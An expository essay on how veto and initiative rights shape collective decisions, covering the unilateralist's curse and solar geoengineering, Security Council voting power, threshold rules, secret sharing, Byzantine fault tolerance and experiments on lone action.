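# Veto rights and initiative rights: how many correct actors a good outcome needs

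## Rights to start and rights to stop

A veto right lets one actor stop a joint action by refusing consent. An initiative right lets one actor start an action without anyone else's consent. Constitutions, treaties, company charters and weapons launch procedures all combine the two, and the mix affects how many people must judge well to stop a bad action or let a good one go ahead.

An example with twenty countries shows the difference between rights to start and rights to stop. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost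 a degree. If the same twenty countries had a treaty that took effect only when all of them ratified it, one country could block it by not ratifying, even if the other nineteen did.

If the cooling would be a disaster, the world avoids it only if all twenty countries hold back. If it would do good, only one country needs to recognize that. The treaty reverses these requirements, since one country with good judgment can block a bad treaty, while a good treaty needs all twenty countries to ratify it.

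The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is a close real-world example. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. It has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, so a state can also withdraw its consent while others are still deciding.

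### The terms

Most rules for joint action fall between initiative rights and veto rights. Under a threshold rule, written k of n, an action goes ahead when at least k of the n members approve it. Every member has an initiative right if k is 1 and a veto right if k is n. The cooling example is in effect a 1-of-20 rule, although nobody voted for it. When k is between 1 and n, as in an ordinary majority vote, no single member has either right.

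The threshold need not be the same in both directions. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposed that countries should need a supermajority to increase the amount of sunlight they block, while a minority could reduce it. Behind the proposal lies a comparison of two mistakes. Let L₁ be the loss when an action goes ahead that should not have, and L₂ the loss when an action that should have gone ahead does not. Then

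λ = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

measures how heavily the mistake of acting weighs against the mistake of not acting. In a criminal trial λ is large, since convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The larger λ is, the better a high threshold looks.

A correct actor is one who judges accurately whether an action is good and acts on that judgment. A minister who thinks a treaty is good but votes against it to please a domestic faction is not a correct actor, and neither is one who votes sincerely but misjudges the treaty.

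The default is what happens if nobody makes a decision, and it can involve change. If no country cools the planet, greenhouse gases keep accumulating. Defaults can also differ between institutions in which participation is voluntary. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, gives an example in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A government that does nothing normally stays outside a treaty, because states have to opt in, but it is bound by World Health Organization regulations, which apply to every member state that does not explicitly reject them.

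### Rights, abilities and motives

A "right" here means any effective power, whether or not it comes from law. In solar cooling, what a state may legally do can differ greatly from what it is able to do. Each state has exclusive authority over its own airspace. States must also prevent significant harm across borders, which can require them to assess impacts and consult their neighbours, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Climate Interventions FAQ Spotlight* notes that these duties do not prohibit a state from deploying aerosols on its own. Many states could therefore start legally.

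Fewer states have the physical ability. Money is not the main obstacle, since a United Nations science brief (2025) cites an estimate of as little as $20 billion for one degree of cooling. Weitzman thought that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade, though he added "if unopposed". In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered the technical requirements separately from the opposition. They asked which states could, without help, achieve 1°C of cooling by the middle of the century, a pace they consider unwise. This would take a hundred or more high-altitude aircraft of a type that does not yet exist. Only ten states appear to have the aerospace industry to build them: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil.

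Horton and colleagues argue that only two of the ten capable states, the United States and China, have enough power in every area to push such a programme through against strong opposition. They also argue that either could prevent the other eight from doing so, but they think it is impossible to know in the abstract whether the two could stop each other. The conclusion is provisional and assumes that no third superpower appears before mid-century. If it is right, the United States and China each hold something like a veto over the other eight, although no treaty grants it.

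A state that can cool the planet alone may not intend to. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* argues that a state considering a solo programme would face definite drawbacks soon and uncertain benefits much later, so a rational leader would probably decline. But a voting rule does little to stop a state that has already decided to act. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations able to cool the planet, four of which agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth also wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Unless the four can physically restrain the fifth, the nominal 3-of-5 rule is in effect a 1-of-5 rule, because one nation can start the cooling alone.

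Sovereignty lets each state decide whether to join a treaty, but this right is usually much weaker than a veto, though people often call it one. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions, it did not stop other countries from joining. Barrett points out that its refusal made Russia's ratification essential for the protocol to enter into force. While that was the case, Russia had a veto over the whole protocol. Each of the 44 states named in the test ban treaty can veto its entry into force, but none can prevent another country from choosing not to test.

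A power to propose is weaker than an initiative right. Any government can draft a treaty and invite others to a conference, and a committee member can put down a motion, but neither step changes anything until enough others agree. A country with an initiative right can act without that agreement. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "taking the initiative". A power to propose can still matter a great deal when only one body holds it, because that body can in effect veto a measure by not proposing it.

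An actor who does harm by blocking or starting something may be mistaken about its effects, or may understand them and want something else. The two best-known analyses of solo cooling differ on this point. Bostrom and colleagues assume that cooling has one true value for the common good, which every country cares about and estimates with some random error. From this they derive the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to be taken too often when each of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. In Weitzman's model, each country judges whether cooling is good for itself, so countries with different climates can disagree without any of them being wrong. The Royal Society's *Solar Radiation Modification Policy Briefing* also raises the concern that a nation acting in its own self-interest could cause large regional effects elsewhere.

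Sharing evidence can correct an honest error, but it won't change the behaviour of a country that gains from what harms its neighbour. The others have to pay, threaten or outvote that country. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a country is mistaken or pursuing its own interest. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council reflect national interests, while others may reflect different estimates of what serves the common good. When the United States vetoed a draft resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the text would impede peace talks. That could have been a sincere estimate, but a government defending an interest would have had good reason to make the same argument.

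### Outcomes that need many hands

So far the number of actors needed has depended on who may start or stop something. Some outcomes need many contributors whatever the voting rule, because of how the thing itself works. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the relevant distinction in 1983, for public goods, meaning goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. If xᵢ is the effort of country i, the amount X that everyone enjoys can take three forms:

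- best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so only the largest single effort counts;
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so the smallest effort sets the level for all;
- summation: X = x₁ + … + xₙ, so every contribution adds something.

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett imagines an impact 25 years away and argues that a single country would find it worthwhile to deflect the asteroid alone, so international cooperation would be unnecessary. The country that gains most has reason to pay for the whole project if its own benefit, B₁, is greater than the cost, C. Barrett thinks polio vaccines met this condition, with the United States as the country that gained most.

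A best-shot good can still need several countries to pay for it. If the cost C is greater than B₁, the largest benefit to any single country, but smaller than the total benefit to all countries, the project is worth doing but no country will do it alone. Barrett's example is the international fusion reactor ITER. Only one reactor is needed, and a group of countries shares its cost.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, since a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. According to figures Barrett takes from a history of the campaign, eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control would have and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. It still nearly failed. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he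 had met. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted that anyone could have finished the job after that. Although no rule gave Somalia a veto over eradication, its inability to contain the disease could have made the whole effort fail.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summation good. When Barrett wrote, shortly after the 2007 Bali climate conference, the two largest emitters, the United States and China, each produced no more than a quarter of the total. One country's abstention does not ruin the effort, but each country has a reason to leave the work to the others. This is also why the Kyoto Protocol could meet its legal threshold and still, in Barrett's judgment, do little for the atmosphere.

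A joint project therefore requires both a number of approvals, set by the rule, and a number of contributors, set by the task. Abolishing vetoes lowers only the number of approvals. If any single country could launch an eradication campaign, completing it would still require every country.

Restraint is also a weakest-link good, because the planet is safe from an unwise attempt to cool it only if every state able to make one abstains. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, because a pathogen released anywhere leaves every other country vulnerable.

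### The argument for scarce vetoes

The number of correct actors an institution needs matters more if such actors are rare. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They also take seriously the possibility that only a minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, hold accurate moral views and act on them. A few such people may be enough if they can start good projects on their own, but they may achieve nothing if they need approval from everyone, or even from a majority.

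Put together, these considerations yield an argument about how institutions should share out power:

1. Vetoes stop catastrophic acts. Where each member can refuse consent, one correct actor is enough to prevent a disastrous joint action.
2. Ambitious good projects need joint consent. They change conditions for everyone, so where everyone has a veto, everyone has to approve.
3. Correct actors are few.
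4. Therefore spreading vetoes trades safety for achievement. Each additional veto makes a disastrous act less likely, and it makes the best projects less likely too.

The argument is plausible, but both premises have exceptions. Premise 1 covers only catastrophes that somebody has to start with the consent of others. An asteroid will hit unless someone acts, so a veto over deflecting it would itself be dangerous. Premise 2 does not hold for a polio vaccine, which one country could develop without asking anyone.

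The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that only correct actors approve good projects. People also approve good projects by luck, for payment, or because the project suits them. Rich countries that had long been free of smallpox had an interest in eradicating it elsewhere because they could then stop vaccinating at home, and they did not need accurate moral views to see that. Unanimity among n members requires n approvals, but considerably fewer than n of them may come from correct actors.

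## Counting the correct actors under a voting threshold

Correct actors approve good proposals and refuse bad ones. Under a k-of-n rule, k correct actors can therefore pass a good proposal even if everyone else refuses. A blocking group of n − k + 1 correct actors can stop a bad proposal whatever the others do, because only k − 1 members remain to approve it.

The two numbers always have the same sum:

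k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

Lowering the threshold by one means that a good project needs one correct actor fewer, while stopping a bad one takes one more. In a body of nine members the numbers are:

| Threshold k | Correct actors to guarantee a good project | Correct actors to guarantee stopping a bad one | Correct actors to guarantee both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

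A body usually adopts its voting rule before it knows which proposals will come up, so it may want both guarantees. It then needs as many correct actors as the larger of the two numbers. Because the two numbers sum to n + 1, the larger is at least (n + 1)/2, and a simple majority reaches that minimum exactly when n is odd. In a body of ten, the lowest possible number of correct actors that secures both guarantees is six.

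If fewer than half the members are correct, no threshold guarantees both that good projects pass and that bad ones fail. With three correct actors out of nine, a threshold of 3 or less guarantees that good projects pass, and a threshold of 7 or more guarantees that bad ones fail. Thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 guarantee neither. So if correct actors are a small minority, a possibility MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously, a simple majority guarantees neither outcome, and the designers of an institution have to choose which guarantee they want.

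The guarantees also fail if someone can act outside the rule, like the fifth nation that would cool the planet however the vote went. Cryptography can sometimes prevent this by making the action impossible without enough participants. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a secret, such as the key that signs a company's cheques, into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing. When k is 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each executive holds another point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point leaves every height equally possible. For a larger k, the scheme uses a polynomial curve that takes k points to determine.

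Shamir warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group. For a robust scheme he suggested n = 2k − 1, which is majority rule. The owners can then lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, while thieves who steal k − 1 of the remaining pieces cannot. In a vote, a lost piece corresponds to a wrongful refusal and a stolen piece to a wrongful approval.

### From guarantees to probabilities

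A guarantee has to hold even if all the other members vote wrongly, which will rarely happen. Suppose that three of nine members are correct and each of the other six tosses a coin to decide their vote. Under majority rule, a good project needs only two of the six to approve, which happens with probability 57/64, or 0.89. A bad project fails with the same probability. Under unanimity, all six have to approve a good project, so it passes with probability 1/64.

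Now suppose that nobody is always correct. Five actors each judge a proposal rightly with probability p = 0.8, independently of one another. A good project passes if at least k of them are right, with probability

P = Σ (from j = k to 5) C(5, j) · 0.8ʲ · 0.2⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j actors from five. A bad project fails if at least 5 − k + 1 of them are right.

| Threshold k | A good project passes | A bad project fails |
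|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one may act) | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.74 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.993 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

Requiring unanimity loses two good projects in three, even though each actor is right four times out of five. Moving from three approvals to four cuts the chance that a bad project goes ahead from about 6% to under 1%, but raises the chance of losing a good one from 6% to 26%. Whether to make that change depends on how bad each mistake would be. The figures also assume the actors err independently. If all five relied on the same report and always agreed, every threshold would give 0.8 in both columns.

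### Coleman's measures of power

A different approach leaves aside who is right and asks how much power a rule gives to the body and to each member. The sociologist James Coleman developed it in a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published it in 1971. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, considered every possible set of members who might vote yes and counted each set once. A body of n members has 2ⁿ such sets, or coalitions. Let W be the number of coalitions large enough to pass a proposal, and let sᵢ be the number of these that would fail if member i left. Coleman's three measures are then:

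- the body's power to act: A = W / 2ⁿ;
- member i's power to prevent action: Pᵢ = sᵢ / W;
- member i's power to initiate action: Iᵢ = sᵢ / (2ⁿ − W).

The first measure is the chance that a proposal passes if every coalition is equally likely. The second is the chance that member i could defeat a proposal that is passing, and the third is the chance that member i could make a failing proposal pass. *Voting Power* (2012) credits Coleman as perhaps the first to appreciate the difference between the second and third measures, which both describe an individual member's power.

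A person with a veto right has a power to prevent action, Pᵢ, of 1, and a person with an initiative right has a power to initiate action, Iᵢ, of 1. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the example of a fire alarm that anyone can set off. With five people in the building, 31 of the 32 possible coalitions can raise the alarm, so A, the proportion of coalitions that can act, is 31/32. Each person's Iᵢ is 1, but their Pᵢ is only 1/31, because one person's restraint matters only if the other four also hold back. If all five had to agree, A would be 1/32, Pᵢ would be 1 and Iᵢ would be 1/31.

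The measures are linked by the formula

Iᵢ = Pᵢ × A / (1 − A)

When A is one half, as under a simple majority with an odd number of members, each member's power to block equals their power to initiate. When A is small, even a member with a complete veto has little power to initiate. A falls quickly as the threshold rises. In a nine-member body it is 0.50 for five votes, 0.25 for six, 0.09 for seven, 0.02 for eight and 0.002 for nine. Hosli and Dörfler also found a non-linear fall in *Why is change so slow?*, their study of the prospects for reform of the United Nations Security Council.

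John Maynard Keynes made essentially this point in 1943, during the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund. The United States, which then had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four fifths, so that it could block them. Keynes objected that the rule would limit American power to bring about changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. According to Leech, the Americans insisted because they did not trust the new institutions. Leech calculated that the United States had complete power to prevent decisions at the 85% threshold that the Fund used for special decisions when he wrote. Its power to initiate decisions was close to zero, as were all the other measures of power for the five largest members.

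### The Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes, and under the text of the UN Charter these must include all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A winning coalition therefore consists of the five permanent members and at least four of the ten rotating ones. There are

C(10,4) + C(10,5) + … + C(10,10) = 848

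such coalitions out of 2¹⁵ = 32,768, so the Council's power to act is 2.6%. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, set out the calculation in full.

Every winning coalition needs each permanent member, so a permanent member's power to prevent is 848/848 = 1. Its power to initiate is 848/31,920, or about 0.027. A rotating member is decisive only when exactly three of the other nine rotating members also vote yes, which happens in 84 coalitions. Its power to prevent is 0.099 and its power to initiate is about 0.003.

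Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to act, again including those of the five permanent members. At least two of the six rotating members had to agree, so 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions were winning, or 2.8%. Coleman described the original Council as nearly immobilized and concluded that enlargement reduced its power further. Felsenthal and Machover found an error in his published figures for the Council's power to act, but the corrected figures still show a slight fall.

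These calculations treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, following the text of the Charter. In practice, permanent members have been able to abstain without blocking a resolution since 1946. The United Nations' *Voting System* page says a permanent member can do this if it does not fully agree with a resolution but does not want to veto it. Felsenthal and Machover repeated the calculation with three equally likely choices for each permanent member (yes, no or abstain) and two for each rotating member. The power to act rises to 4.0% (9,949 winning patterns out of 248,832), and a rotating member's power to prevent action triples, to 0.30. They say it is debatable whether the three choices are equally likely.

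The 2.6% and 4.0% figures don't estimate how often the Council passes resolutions, because governments consult before they vote and sponsors can drop a text that is sure to fail. Leech defends weighting all coalitions equally as a description of members' rights, since each member is free to vote either way. Coleman said that his analysis could not by itself predict behaviour.

Weighting coalitions by how likely their members are to cooperate can greatly change the results. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) considers a legislature in which three parties hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes. Any two of them can form a majority, so the classical measures give all three equal power. If the largest party is ideologically isolated, its power falls towards zero as the index gives more weight to cohesive coalitions.

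### Safety and liveness in computing

Computer scientists face a similar trade-off when several machines keep copies of the same data and some may be faulty. "Safety" means that nothing bad ever happens, and "liveness" means that something good eventually does. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a file service in which safety means that the copies behave like one computer carrying out one operation at a time, and liveness means that users eventually receive replies.

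Castro and Liskov assume that up to f of the n machines may behave in any way at all, and that messages may arrive late. They show why the system needs at least 3f + 1 machines:

1. The f faulty machines may never reply, so the system must be able to proceed after n − f replies.
2. The machines that have not replied may just be slow. All f faulty machines could then be among those that did reply.
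3. At least n − 2f of the replies come from sound machines, and these must outnumber the f faulty ones. Therefore n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

A system needs at least four machines to tolerate one faulty machine, and three of the four must agree on each step. A group large enough to decide is called a quorum. Any two quorums of three share at least two machines, and at least one of those is correct. Because a correct machine never endorses two conflicting operations for the same place in the sequence, the system cannot accept both. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) attributes safety to the overlap between quorums, and liveness to the existence of a quorum without faulty machines.

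An ordinary vote needs only 2f + 1 members to ensure that f wrong ones can neither pass a bad proposal nor block a good one. A committee can set a deadline and count silence as refusal, but Castro and Liskov's machines cannot safely treat a late message as a sign of a fault, so they need f additional machines.

The trade-off between passing good projects and blocking bad ones also resembles the n + 1 count. Under a k-of-n rule, a good project can still pass with up to n − k wrong members, and a bad project still fails with up to k − 1. These numbers sum to n − 1, one less than the whole membership. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) proves a close parallel for networks in which messages arrive within a known time and users can only listen. The shares of faulty machines that a system can tolerate while staying safe and while staying live must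 sum to less than 1.

If a system keeps running when 40% of its machines are faulty and silent, the other 60% must be able to confirm a transaction without them. If that 60% were corrupt, it could show two users conflicting histories. The limit loosens if users can share what they have received, because they can then discover the conflict.

The limit is stricter when messages may be late by an unknown amount. Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* that twice the share of faulty actors tolerable for liveness, plus the share tolerable for safety, cannot exceed 1. If the two shares are equal, each is at most one third, in line with the 3f + 1 bound. They add that some users may reasonably prefer safety, because a single inconsistency breaks it, whereas liveness fails only if the system shuts out a transaction forever. Operators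 can often restore liveness by removing faulty machines, but a group that fails to approve deflecting an asteroid may not get a second chance to vote.

Keeping copies consistent is a different problem from choosing good projects. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their safety property does not stop a faulty user from writing garbage to a shared file. The sound machines will all store the same garbage. A system that satisfies the liveness property also carries out harmful requests as reliably as useful ones if the user has permission to make them. A sound machine only has to follow a written procedure, whereas a correct actor has to judge whether a project is good.

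### What the count leaves out

The n + 1 result assumes that every member's vote counts equally. When votes count unequally, it matters which members are correct as well as how many. In the Security Council as the Charter describes it, nine correct actors can guarantee a good resolution only if they include all five permanent members. Stopping a bad one takes seven correct rotating members or one correct permanent member. Felsenthal and Machover show that the same rule results from giving each permanent member seven votes and each rotating member one, and requiring 39 votes out of 45.

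The count can overstate how many correct actors a good project needs when some members abstain. If a body counts only the votes cast and four of its nine members stay away, three correct actors can pass the project against two opponents. They cannot rely on this, because the other four might turn up and vote no.

The number of correct actors also matters only once a proposal comes to a vote. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew attention to agenda control, which *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes as power exercised by keeping options off the table. A chair with the sole power to propose can stop even k correct actors from passing a good project by not proposing it.

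Correct actors who agree that something should be done could also lose if the agenda has several versions of a project and they disagree about which to support. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) gives an invented election in which 57% of voters prefer the same three candidates to the other two, but split their first choices among the three. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, one of the other two is elected with 22%. Under that rule, a group needs more than three quarters of the voters to be sure of electing one of its three favourites. It needs just over half under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers the votes.

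Finally, the count treats each proposal as fixed, so it leaves out bargaining. Coleman did this deliberately. Leech explains that Coleman rejected an earlier measure, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, because it treated voting as a contest for a prize that the winners divide. Coleman thought most collective decisions, such as passing a law, have consequences that the members cannot divide. But members can often amend a proposal or ask for something else in return for their votes. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) notes that economists still have no unified theory of voting power and bargaining. If some members approve a good project in return for payment, it can pass with fewer correct actors than the count requires, but at a higher cost.

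## When everyone means well and some misjudge

The best threshold depends on how many of the proposals are bad, how often members err, and how serious each mistake is. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) combines these factors in one model. In the model, members of an organization want the same thing but judge projects with some error, so rival interests and bargaining play no part.

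Hierarchies and polyarchies are two alternatives to committees. In a hierarchy, a project passes from each level to the next and goes ahead only if every level approves it, so everyone has a veto right. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it, so everyone has an initiative right.

### The best threshold

Let p₁ be the chance that a member approves a good project and p₂ the chance that a member approves a bad one, with p₁ greater than p₂. If a share α of the proposals are good, a good project gains z₁ and a bad one loses z₂, then

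β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

is the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones. When β is 1, approving proposals at random breaks even. The earlier measure λ compared only the sizes of the two mistakes, whereas β also takes in how common bad proposals are.

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 makes a difference only to projects that get exactly k approvals. It is a good idea if those projects lose more than they gain on average. The number of ways to choose the k approving members is the same for good and bad projects, so it cancels out. A good project is more likely than a bad one to get exactly k approvals by the factor

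R(k) = (p₁/p₂)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A project with k approvals is worth having if R(k) is at least β. Since R(k) rises with k, the best threshold is the smallest k for which this holds.

Take five members with p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2. Each approval then multiplies R by 4 and each refusal divides it by 4, which gives these best rules:

| β | Best rule for five members |
|---|---|
| below 1/1024 | approve everything |
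| 1/1024 to 1/64 | any one member may start |
| 1/64 to 1/4 | two approvals |
| 1/4 to 4 | majority |
| 4 to 64 | four approvals |
| 64 to 1024 | unanimity |
| above 1024 | reject everything |

If half the proposals are good, unanimity is best only when a bad project does at least 64 times as much harm as a good one does good. Letting any one member act alone is best only when that imbalance is reversed. Some decisions probably have stakes this lopsided, but most committee decisions don't.

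The case for unanimity also weakens quickly as a body grows. Suppose β is 100. Five members should require all five approvals, but 21 members should require 13, and 101 members should require 53. In each case approvals must outnumber refusals by at least five, because that margin determines how strong the evidence is. Unanimity among 101 such members would be the best rule only if β were at least 4⁹⁹, a number with sixty digits. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best rule approaches a simple majority as the body grows, provided that members are as likely to refuse a good project as to approve a bad one. If members refuse good projects more often than they approve bad ones, and β is below 1, the best threshold is lower than a majority.

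A hierarchy takes up less of its members' time than a committee, an advantage the table leaves out. In a committee, all five members study every proposal. In a five-level hierarchy, the first refusal ends the matter, so with the same numbers an average of only 1.25 people study a bad project and 3.4 study a good one. In a polyarchy that stops at the first approval, these two averages are swapped. An organization that receives many bad proposals may therefore prefer a chain of vetoes.

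### The unilateralist's curse

Sah and Stiglitz sort projects into good and bad. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues apply to solar cooling, a project can have any value V, positive or negative. Each of N agents acts if V plus that agent's error is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent leans towards action or against it. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent starts a harmful project is

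P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose a project is worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent alone would start it 16% of the time. With five agents, somebody starts it 58% of the time, and with twenty, as in the solar cooling example, 97% of the time. If the five took a majority vote instead, the project would go ahead about 3% of the time.

The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes how larger groups can judge better by combining their members' judgments. The average of many independent estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, but the highest estimate drifts further above it, and under initiative rights the person with the highest estimate decides whether to act. A plausible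 historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have imported them but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Veto rights cause the reverse error, in which the group blocks projects it should carry out. If a project is worth +1 and any of five agents can block it, the lowest estimate decides, and the group loses the project 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Some members veto in order to be paid for relenting, but the model gives the same result when all five agents want the best outcome.

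### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the agents to share what they know before anyone acts. This isn't always possible, since the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes the disputed action is releasing information. Agents can also still disagree after hearing everything.

Agents who cannot talk can still allow for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best cut-off when project values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and good and bad projects are equally common. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while two agents should each require 0.54 and four should each require 1. With four agents, raising the cut-off from zero to 1 reduces the chance that someone starts a project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that nobody starts a project worth +1 from under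 0.1% to 6%.

A third possibility is for agents to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide whether to act. It hardly matters who decides, as long as that person isn't chosen for a trait linked to optimism. If only the tallest agent may act, for example, the chance of starting the project worth −1 falls from 58% to 16%. More realistic versions include obeying existing laws and customs, holding a vote among everyone able to act, or imagining how such a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced broad agreement on guidelines.

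Deciding who should vote can be difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot undertake a project because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among only those who can act excludes these people and so favours action. National laws have a similar problem, since the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

### Do people correct for the curse?

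One objection is that the curse affects only naive agents. A rational agent would notice that their decision matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others have probably all seen signs that the project is bad, and together those signs outweigh one favourable impression, so the agent should hold back.

But if every agent follows this reasoning and holds back regardless of their own impression, their inaction is no evidence about the project, and those with a favourable impression again have reason to act on it. When all agents follow the same strategy, the stable outcome is that those with an unfavourable impression never act and those with a favourable one act only some of the time.

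Suppose there are fifteen agents, each of whom judges rightly 75% of the time, and that good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally. Each agent with a favourable impression then acts with a probability of about 15%. The results are:

| How the fifteen decide | A bad project starts | A good project never starts |
|---|---|---|
| Each trusts their own impression | 99% | almost never |
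| Each corrects rationally | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The objection is right that rational agents avoid near-certain disaster, even as their number grows. But they still make many more mistakes than they would by voting, because without communication they leave most of their combined knowledge unused.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how far people make the correction, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, members of the public played games for money. In every case, everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

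*Unilateralist*, a simulation Baldava wrote for a 2025 course, reconstructs one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member imposes box B. Each member privately receives a clue that points to one box, along with the chance that the clue is right, which ranges from 51% to 100%. Members must decide how reliable a clue for box B has to be before they impose that box on everybody.

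Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. When their own information suggested that an event was only slightly better than the alternative, people often imposed it, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible if things turned out badly, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so participants imposed events too often. Aversion to responsibility reduced this overuse when only a few people could impose events and they knew the stakes were high.

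Baldava fitted rough formulas to the data from the game. In these formulas, the average clue that members demanded was about 76% in a group of three and less than one percentage point higher in a group of forty. Under the best strategy, members would demand about 75% in the group of three but 96% in the group of forty. These figures are the programmer's approximations, not results of the original study, but they suggest that people may be about cautious enough in small groups and fail to adjust when the group is large. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar added about four points in the simulation.

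This is mildly reassuring about the most dangerous technologies, if few actors have them and all understand the danger. It is less reassuring about technologies that thousands of laboratories can use. The experiments also don't show how people behave when they hold vetoes. Someone who blocks a project alone also risks blame, but others may find it much harder to see the harm from a lost opportunity.

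### When lone action does good

Another objection is that the curse exists but doesn't do much damage. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal caution might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of the colleagues who had access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. The essay argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already suppress lone action, so a further norm against it would do more harm than good.

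Some of the examples fit the model better than others. Semmelweis fits best, because he urged doctors to wash their hands before examining patients, and the colleagues who dismissed him also wanted their patients to live. The authorities who opposed Schindler and Tubman did not share their aims, so those cases do not show well-meaning people reaching different estimates. Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false, is remembered for declining to set a response in motion, so his case supports vetoes more than initiative.

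Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse may have brought lone action closer to the right level. The curse would then be useful in some periods and harmful in others.

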